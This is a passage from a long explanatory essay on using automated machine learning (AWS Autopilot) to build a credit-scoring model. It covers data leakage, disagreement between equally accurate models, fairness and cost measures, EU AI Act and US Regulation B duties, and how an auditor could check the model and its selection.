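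| Choosing the most predictive columns using all the data | 1.9 points |
| Letting copies of 20% of the test cases into the training data | 1.5 points |
| Rescaling numbers using all the data | About 0 |
| Filling gaps with a median taken from all the data | About 0 |

The first mistake matters for postcodes. An analyst might replace each postcode with its past default rate, which turns 2,000 categories into one number. If the calculation includes the validation loans and each postcode has ten loans, a validation loan's own outcome makes up about a tenth of its postcode's rate. Sharma tested this with random categories unrelated to the outcome. The false gain was 1.2 points with ten cases per category and 5.9 points with two.

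Software can prevent most of these processing mistakes by splitting the data first, as Autopilot does, and it is less likely than a tired analyst to skip this step. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* also describes a program that traced test data through 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, and 93% of its warnings were correct. But the lender can still cause a leak by calculating the default rates before uploading the file, and no service can determine from a column of numbers when a clerk entered them. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide illegitimate columns into types, because judging them takes knowledge of the field. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) also makes leakage a central concern about push-button machine learning, because the people it helps most are the least likely to know what to look for.

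*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends specifying when the prediction is made, checking where each column came from, and removing anything that would not be available then. For the lender, that is the day of application. The guide also warns that a high score may be a reason to investigate but is not evidence that the pipeline is clean.

Someone who trusts only scores could still catch the leak with a better test. Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers often look for leakage by using a model on a small scale first. The lender could have the model score new applicants for a few months without acting on the results. These applicants would have no late fees yet, so the model might make odd predictions on the first day. A subtler leak, such as the length of the loan, might show up only after enough of those loans had been repaid or defaulted.

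The same delay affects how the lender should split its data by date. If it takes a year to learn whether a loan has gone bad, the lender would not have known the outcomes of its 2024 loans at the start of 2025, so it could not have used them to train a model then. To test on loans from 2025, it should train on those from 2021 to 2023 and skip 2024. Liashkov and colleagues criticise the date-based splits in an existing benchmark for leaving no such gap.

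A table of past loans also leaves out the applicants whom the lender rejected, and no way of splitting the data can fix that. If the new model approves people whom the lender used to refuse, its validation score is little evidence of how they will repay. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in an autism study, which left out borderline cases and so tested its model on the easier ones.

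### Equal scores, different applicants

Two clean models with the same honest score can still disagree about who gets a loan. Here are two models' decisions on 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would default:

| Applicants | Number | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, low debts | 800 | Repay | Approve | Approve |
| Self-employed | 50 | Repay | Refuse | Approve |
| Recently changed jobs | 50 | Repay | Approve | Refuse |
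| High debts | 60 | Default | Refuse | Refuse |
| No warning signs | 40 | Default | Approve | Approve |

Both models are 91% accurate, with each wrong about 90 of the 1,000 applicants. Each misses 40 defaulters and refuses 50 good borrowers, so their mistakes cost the lender the same amount. Yet the models disagree about 100 applicants. A bigger test set would not help the lender choose between them if the same pattern held among all applicants. Self-employed applicants have a strong reason to prefer one model, even though the lender has no financial reason to prefer either.

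Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of this. Both compare a baseline model with all the competing models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the lender switched from the baseline to one competitor. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline. If model A is the baseline and model B the only competitor, both are 10%. If there is also a model C that approves the self-employed and the job-changers but refuses 50 of the 800 people with steady jobs, ambiguity rises to 15%. Discrepancy stays at 10%, because C also disagrees with A about 100 people.

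When a model of similar accuracy replaces the baseline, the share of predictions that change cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the accuracy loss allowed, because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. For a model with 85% accuracy and an allowed loss of one point, the limit is 31%. In a well-known dataset on reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the predictions for more than 17% of people, and that predictions for 44% of people depended on which model was chosen.

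Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, offer the best evidence that the problem can be smaller. They built 78 models of similar accuracy to predict which people leaving prison in Catalonia would reoffend. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off, whose cases were uncertain anyway.

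The two studies' findings are closer than they first appear. Marx and colleagues searched for the competing model that disagreed most, while Singh and Castillo averaged disagreement over pairs of models. Even in Catalonia, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others for roughly 30% of people. Singh and Castillo also required their models to satisfy rules about fairness and about which factors could raise a person's risk, which they suggest may have made the predictions more alike. At their rates of disagreement, the choice between two good models would decide about 27 of the lender's 300 daily applications.

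Autopilot's users have some reason for reassurance. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared AutoGluon, which Autopilot uses, with its rival H2O on 28 datasets. AutoGluon produced more models that performed almost equally well, but their predictions were more alike than those of H2O's models. AutoGluon's models also mostly agreed on which columns mattered, while H2O's agreed less. Some of this difference in explanations may come from the measurements, because the team calculated importance slightly differently for the two tools.

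Models with nearly equal scores can have different explanations, which allows a form of abuse that Woźnica and colleagues call x-hacking. A lender that wanted to appear fair could look through its near-equal models, pick one that ranks income first and postcode eleventh, and present that ranking as the finding. The researchers know of no AutoML tool that warns users about this or shows how much the explanations differ, so they released a free package, ARSA ML, that measures the difference.

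In 2022 Black, Raghavan and Barocas discussed settling the disputed cases by combining the models or choosing one at random. Singh and Castillo object that a combination is harder to interpret and that people tend to dislike having a lottery decide. Instead, they give each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the prisoner. A lender following this rule would approve anyone whom at least one good model approves, but approving the disputed applicants is profitable only if more than 10 in 11 of them repay.

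Two other approaches try to reduce the disagreement. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use validation data to find regions where some of the models are biased, and correct those models' predictions there. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which is about medicine, reports that ensembles that can withhold a prediction gave fewer conflicting predictions and were more accurate. The second approach would suit this lender because it already employs loan officers, who could decide the cases where the ensemble gives no prediction.

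To find those cases, the lender needs more than one model, but it may not need many. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small set of models came close to the result from about two million, if the set was varied enough. The lender could run Autopilot several times on different samples of its loans, keep the best few candidates from each run, and flag any applicant on whom they disagree. Doing this would be slower and more expensive with a service that returned only one model and one score for each job.

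### What one measure leaves out

Autopilot ranks candidate models mainly by one measure of prediction quality, so anything that measure ignores has little effect on the ranking. Accuracy, for example, ignores how harmful each kind of error is. Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, on people released in 2019. It was 71.5% accurate, against 63.6% for a CatBoost model. But about 71% of those people did not reoffend, so a tool that predicted nobody would reoffend would have been almost as accurate as RisCanvi. RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who did reoffend, while CatBoost missed 12%. However, CatBoost wrongly flagged 47% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with RisCanvi's 5%. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before they can say which model is better.

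The lender can put dollar figures on its mistakes. Take two models tested on 3,000 loans, 300 of which defaulted:

| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 87% |
| Defaulters missed | 200 | 120 |
| Good borrowers refused | 70 | 270 |
| Cost of the mistakes | $1,035,000 | $735,000 |

A search that optimizes for accuracy would choose the first model and cost the lender $300,000. The choice of measure can also change which product looks better. In tests by Woźnica and colleagues, AutoGluon had higher accuracy than H2O on 24 of 28 datasets, but H2O had higher recall (the share of positive cases a model finds) on 25.

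An average can also hide very different results for different groups. A model that catches 210 of 300 defaulters (70%) might catch 180 of the 225 on lower incomes (80%) but only 30 of the 75 on higher incomes (40%). *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) looks for such gaps in 1.3 million loans from LendingClub, an American lender, by dividing borrowers into three income bands and checking each separately.

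*Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) argues that adding fairness to the search as a second measure could help, because experts in a field could specify what they want to achieve and leave the software to work out how. But it also warns that fairness methods often assume that optimising one more number will produce a fair outcome, when the reality is much more complex.

Reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. If 5% of one group of loan applicants and 15% of another will default, a perfect model approves 95% of the first group and 85% of the second. The model is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means equal approval rates. Software can optimise for either definition, but the lender has to choose one.

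Fairness scores can also be unstable. In Singh and Castillo's study, one kind of scoring system's false alarm rates differed between groups by as much as 30 points on the training data, but by at most 2.5 points on the people released in 2019. A lender could instead see the gap grow. Searching 100 candidates for the smallest gap has the same weakness as searching for the highest accuracy, because some candidates will look fair by luck, especially when a group is small. The lender should therefore also check fairness on untouched loans from more than one year.

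Even so, adding measures can work well. Many models score almost equally, so the lender may be able to gain fairness without losing much accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) turns this idea into a method for choosing models. Singh and Castillo searched among scoring systems within 1% of the best one and reduced the largest gap in error rates to about 5 points on the test data. The ARSA ML package can list the models that are nearly the best on two measures at once. These results suggest that automated search can take fairness into account, but they depend on someone naming the groups and the measure beforehand.

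### Which problems testing can solve

More testing helps with all four problems, but the lender needs different knowledge to run each test:

| Problem | Test that can reveal it | What the lender has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky winner | One score on untouched loans | Nothing about the search |
| A column recorded too late | A trial on new applicants | When staff fill in each column, unless it can wait for the trial |
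| Equal models that disagree | A comparison of their decisions | Which other candidates came close |
| A missing measure | Separate scores for cost, groups and years | What each mistake costs and whom it affects |

The claim that a good score is enough is strongest for the choices AutoML was designed to make. A lender with an untouched test set does not need to know the tree depths, learning rates or number of trials. Without such a test set, the lender could estimate how much to lower the winner's score only if it knew how many candidates the service tried and how similar they were.

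The claim is much weaker for the data. A test on old loans contains every fault in the table, and an agent that writes its own test can repeat its mistakes there. Knowing how the branches keep their records would help, but knowing the algorithm would not. At ten minutes a column, a loan officer could go through all 39 inputs in a working day, while a trial on new applicants might take a year.

Relying only on the validation score is hardest to defend when models with equal scores make different predictions, because all of them have passed the test. A lender, for example, can find the applicants whose outcomes depend on which model was chosen only if it keeps some of the candidate models that the service rejected.

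## Whether a model chosen this way can be audited

The lender has to keep more than the rejected candidate models if it wants an outsider to be able to check its model. Suppose a refused applicant complains in 2028 about a decision from 2027. The lender has retrained its model twice since then, and the analyst who ran the original Autopilot job has left. An auditor has to find out how the lender came to use the old model and how that model treated the applicant.

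### What an auditor needs

The auditor needs the table as the lender uploaded it, a record of where the data came from, and a list of which loans were used for training, validation and testing. Suppose 600 borrowers in the table have two loans each. A random 80/20 split of the loans puts about 192 of those pairs on opposite sides, so the candidate models are evaluated on borrowers whose other loan they were trained on. The auditor can measure this overlap only with a copy of the split.

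The auditor also needs a list of every candidate model, including the rejected ones, and the exact rule used to choose between them. For a job in ensembling mode, "the highest area under the ROC curve" would be an incomplete description of that rule, because Autopilot's choice also depends on prediction speed. The auditor would need the software versions, settings and random seeds to run the work again. To test the model's behaviour, the auditor needs a working copy to try on invented applicants and on real loans from different groups and years.

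Finally, the auditor should be able to find out who approved the model, when, and on what evidence. If the lender let Autopilot deploy the top-scoring model automatically, there may be no one who approved it.

The selected model and the process that selected it need separate audits, because a lender can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a lender ran Autopilot 20 times, scored each winner on its test set and reported only the best score. The model may be good, and tests on invented applicants would find nothing wrong with it, but the reported score is too high. Another lender might run one job, log everything and report the score honestly, yet end up with an unacceptable model that refuses self-employed people who would have repaid.

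### Duties under the EU AI Act

A lender that scores applicants in the European Union will have to keep much of this record by law. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. COBALT, a law firm, lists creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses whose duties start on 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that date, along with 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. It postponed both sets of duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

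The same regulation exempts older systems, so if the lender puts its model into use in November 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the lender makes significant changes to the design. Retraining could be hard to classify, because a new Autopilot job might replace a single boosted-tree model with a large ensemble. That looks like a change of design even though the lender ran the same job with the same settings.

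#### Who has to do what

Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses one. A lender that buys a finished credit score is normally just a deployer. A lender that trains its own model with Autopilot is probably both, with AWS supplying the tools. So a lender with no programmers may take on a provider's duties by using an AutoML service.

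AWS would still have some obligations. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies tools or services for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the July 2026 changes, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. The Commission's AI Office may also publish template contract terms, which would help a small lender negotiating with Amazon.

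Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. If the lender switched from Autopilot to AutoGluon, it would lose the right to an agreement but gain access to the code, and would probably be better off if its staff could read that code.

The rules differ for the language model that reads loan officers' notes. If a company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose, it becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender should therefore read the terms of use before building on the model.

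#### What the lender has to write down

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation. Several items fit the lender's Autopilot job closely:

- the steps in development, including any third-party tools and how the provider used them
- what the system optimises for, and the reasons for the main design choices
- where the data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
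- accuracy for the particular groups on whom the provider intends to use the system
- test logs, with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed

The reasons for design choices will be the hardest to supply. The lender can explain why it chose the area under the ROC curve, but it can say little about why it used particular ensemble weights except that they scored well in cross-validation. The annex does not explicitly require a list of rejected candidates. The test logs might cover them, but a lender could plausibly document only the winning model. Small companies can provide all this documentation in a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*.

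The European Commission's *Article 12* also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the purposes of the logs as revealing new risks and substantial modifications, and supporting monitoring. These purposes all concern the system in operation, so Autopilot's record of its trials does not meet the requirement. The lender must log each application's inputs, the model version, the score and the decision. That log would show the auditor which model refused the applicant in 2027, but not how the lender chose it.

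The documentation must also assess human oversight, including the technical measures that help staff interpret the model's output. A lender might meet this requirement by giving its loan officers SHAP charts. Since even experienced people often misread such charts, the lender should also record whether its own staff could answer questions about them.

### Duties in the United States

American law is stricter about individual refusals than about how a lender chose its model. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* in Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on lending discrimination, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

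The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, requires the stated reasons for refusing credit to match the factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection to credit risk is unclear. If postcode was a main reason, the refusal letter has to include it. The letter need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

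The interpretation accepts several ways of picking the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. The two can disagree, as in this invented scorecard with a pass mark of 70:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just passed | Shortfall against all |
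|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Loan amount | 15 | 25 | 27 | 10 | 12 |
| Years in current job | 5 | 18 | 19 | 13 | 14 |

The first method gives years in current job as the main reason, and the second gives income. With 39 columns, the two methods could produce different sets of four reasons. The lender's ensemble has no points to compare, but SHAP values could be used instead, with either group as the baseline. The interpretation allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two above, but it does not settle whether SHAP values for an ensemble qualify. An auditor would at least need to know which baseline the lender used.

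Refusals are even harder to explain when loan officers are involved. Suppose the model decides the clear cases and passes the borderline ones to an officer. If the officer refuses a borderline applicant, the reasons given must come from both the model and the officer's review, so the lender has to record the officer's reasons as well as the score.

The CFPB issued two circulars about these notices, one in 2022 on complex algorithms and one in 2023 on the use of sample forms. It withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the regulation, so a lender that uses an ensemble still has to give accurate reasons.

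A later change to Regulation B matters more for auditing the selection. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule in effect since July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", commonly called disparate impact. Under such a test, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. A lender facing that kind of claim has a strong reason to record which alternatives it considered and how each affected different groups. Regulation B now gives lenders much less reason to keep those records.

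The auditor must still check the input columns. The Federal Reserve (2010) explained that a credit scoring system may not use race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It may use age, but only if the lender developed and validated the system with accepted statistical methods and revalidates it periodically. If the lender's table includes age, someone must therefore keep checking the model on later borrowers, however well it scored in Autopilot.

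#### What replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American document on checking banks' models until April 17, 2026, when three banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

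The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If all 20,000 loans in the lender's table were outstanding at $10,000 each, they would total $200 million, less than 1% of that threshold. The guidance could still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models, but this lender may not be a bank.

The guidance covers ordinary statistical models and other AI, except generative and agentic AI. It therefore applies to the loan model's boosted trees but not to an agent that builds them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. In the bulletin, the agencies announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

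A small lender could still use the guidance as a free checklist. It recommends examining the model's design and data, comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring it in use. It also recommends "effective challenge", or criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. A lender with no programmers may have nobody who understands the model, in which case it would have to hire someone.

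### An audit of the lender's Autopilot model

Suppose the lender uploaded all 20,000 loans, accepted the default settings and deployed the model the service chose, an ensemble with an area under the ROC curve of 0.853. The table lists the auditor's questions, the files such a job should produce to answer them, and the gaps that remain.

| Question | What the auditor can examine | What is missing | Who can supply it |
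|---|---|---|---|
| Which loans built the model? | The uploaded file and any saved splits | An untouched test set; an account of how staff assembled the table | The lender |
| What else did the search try? | The leaderboard and the base models in each trial | Earlier jobs that the lender discarded | The lender |
| What did the search leave out? | The proposed pipelines, if the job saved them | Why Autopilot proposed those and not others | AWS |
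| Why did this candidate win? | Its scores, the measure and its speed | Why the lender accepted the ranking | The lender |
| Which software did the work? | The job's date and settings | Any versions that the job's files do not record | AWS |
| How does the model treat applicants? | The saved model | Results by group and loan year | The lender |
| Who approved it? | Nothing that Autopilot produces | A signed and dated decision | The lender |

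The auditor could begin by scoring the saved validation loans with the saved model. If the result is 0.853, the lender has kept the right model and the right data. Das and colleagues list both among the 2020 version's output, including copies of the training and validation sets before and after processing. The auditor can compare the two copies to see what happened to a blank income without reading the code.

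The lender uploaded every loan, so it has no test set and can no longer create one from the same table. By 2028, however, it may know how loans from early 2027 turned out. The auditor can score the model on those loans, using the information from the day of application, although they again leave out everyone the lender refused.

The leaderboard covers only one job. To find out whether the lender ran others, the auditor needs the list of jobs in the lender's AWS account, and could check it against the bills, since each job costs money. A lender that ran 20 jobs for good reasons, such as removing a faulty column, should have a note explaining each job.

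Next, the auditor could compare the refusal letters with the model's behaviour. Clarify can save SHAP values for individual cases, and AWS suggests that customers keep these files if they need them for regulatory audits. But a file from the original job covers only past loans, so the lender has to save the reasons for each later refusal when it happens. If 5% of the letters give the wrong reasons, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

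The lender can close most of the gaps with little effort if it starts before the first job. It should set aside 3,000 loans, save the job's output and settings, keep a list of all its jobs, and have a named person sign the decision. This evidence is much harder to reconstruct later. For example, nobody can prove in 2028 that 3,000 loans stayed out of a 2027 search unless someone recorded which loans they were.

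The lender depends on AWS to fill two gaps in an audit. First, the lender's files contain the pipelines that the recommendation model proposed, but not the reasons for them. In ensembling mode, the equivalent gap is how Autopilot decides which sets of algorithms to try. Second, the software that splits the data and generates candidates runs on AWS's systems, and AWS can change it between jobs.

An auditor can partly make up for the missing recommendation model. An auditor who suspects that the search overlooked a simpler or fairer model can build one, such as a scorecard or an explainable boosting machine, and compare it with the chosen model on the same loans. The comparison would show whether the omission mattered, though not why it happened.

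### Running the search again

Das and colleagues listed "educative, transparent and repeatable" as Autopilot's first design principle. How repeatable Autopilot is depends on what the auditor repeats. Scoring the same applicants with the saved model should give the same results, apart from tiny rounding differences. Retraining the winning pipeline should give a very similar model if the auditor has the code, data, settings and seeds, but repeating the whole search is much harder.

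Changes in AWS's software make a search harder to repeat, and so do differences in machine speed. In the 2020 design, trials ran in parallel, and the early results decided which pipeline got most of the later trials. If one machine runs slightly slower the second time, a different pipeline may lead early and get those trials instead. The two searches can then choose different models, even with the same data and seeds. A time limit can have a similar effect, since a slower machine completes fewer trials.

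So a different winner doesn't prove that the lender did anything wrong. If the new winner scores 0.851, the gap of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. The auditor should also compare the two models' decisions, because they may differ for the refused applicant from 2027.

Rerunning the job is also a weak way to catch a lender that picked its best result. Suppose the lender reports a validation score that it says came from a single run, and the auditor runs the job another 19 times. This takes about eight hours at 26 minutes a run, the average in AWS's tests for files of this size. If scores vary randomly between runs, a score from a single run would beat all 19 only one time in 20, so a score that did would be suspicious. But if the lender had secretly kept the best of 20 runs, its score would beat all 19 only about half the time (20 times in 39). With a list of the lender's jobs, the auditor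 could check in minutes how many runs there were.

The lender can avoid much of this trouble by running the search in open-source AutoGluon. It can save its data, settings, seeds and the exact version of the library, which an auditor could install years later. To limit the effect of machine speed, the lender should specify which models to train instead of setting a time limit. The search would give the lender a second model whose selection an auditor can repeat. It would not reproduce the original Autopilot job, because Autopilot decides which configurations to give AutoGluon and how to rank the results. If the second model performs as well on the untouched loans, the lender could use it instead.

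### Better records or better access

Supporters of automation can argue that even an incomplete Autopilot record is better than what most analysts leave. Few of the researchers who tuned models to predict software faults reported their best settings. An analyst who tries 30 models by hand may save only the last one, while Autopilot records failed attempts as well as successful ones.

This is a good argument about the software's part of the work, but an automatic record of ten trials doesn't include the decision to count a renegotiated loan as a default, or the job that the lender deleted because its chart ranked postcode first. An analyst's notebook might explain the first of these. The lender needs both kinds of record, and the automatic one is so detailed that it can seem complete when it isn't.

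Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs, which are all that black-box access provides. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access provides information such as the data, code, documentation and internal test results. The researchers conclude that these two kinds of access justify much more trust than outputs alone, and that auditors should disclose which kind of access they had.

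An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can miss a rare fault. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses applicants who leave their income blank and apply through one of the lender's branches, and that these people make up one applicant in 1,000. An auditor who tests 300 random applicants has a 74% chance of including none of them. With the model file, the auditor could look for decision trees that split on that branch and then test those applicants directly.

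But the paper is mainly about the most advanced AI systems, which accept almost any text. The loan model accepts only 39 columns, and an auditor could easily test 100,000 invented applicants, about 100 of whom would trigger the fault. So for this kind of model, the strongest part of the paper's argument is that auditors need to know how the lender built it. No number of queries would reveal that clerks fill in the late-fee column after the loan starts, or that the lender tried 20 models on its test set.

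American bank supervisors are more permissive. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a vendor may not give a bank its code, data or methods. They still expect the bank to understand the product's design, data and performance, and to compare its predictions with real outcomes. This approach works for checking accuracy, since the lender eventually learns who defaulted. It works less well for auditing how the model was selected, because repayment records don't show which candidate models the vendor's software tried.

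Autopilot's customers are better placed than many buyers of vendor models because they can keep the model file and the data. They already have white-box access to the ensemble but lack some of the outside-the-box information, such as the versions of AWS's software and the basis for its choice of pipelines. AWS could supply much of this by labeling every job with a version number and keeping old versions available to auditors. European lenders will have some leverage to request this information from December 2027, when the duty to make a written agreement starts to apply to systems like theirs.
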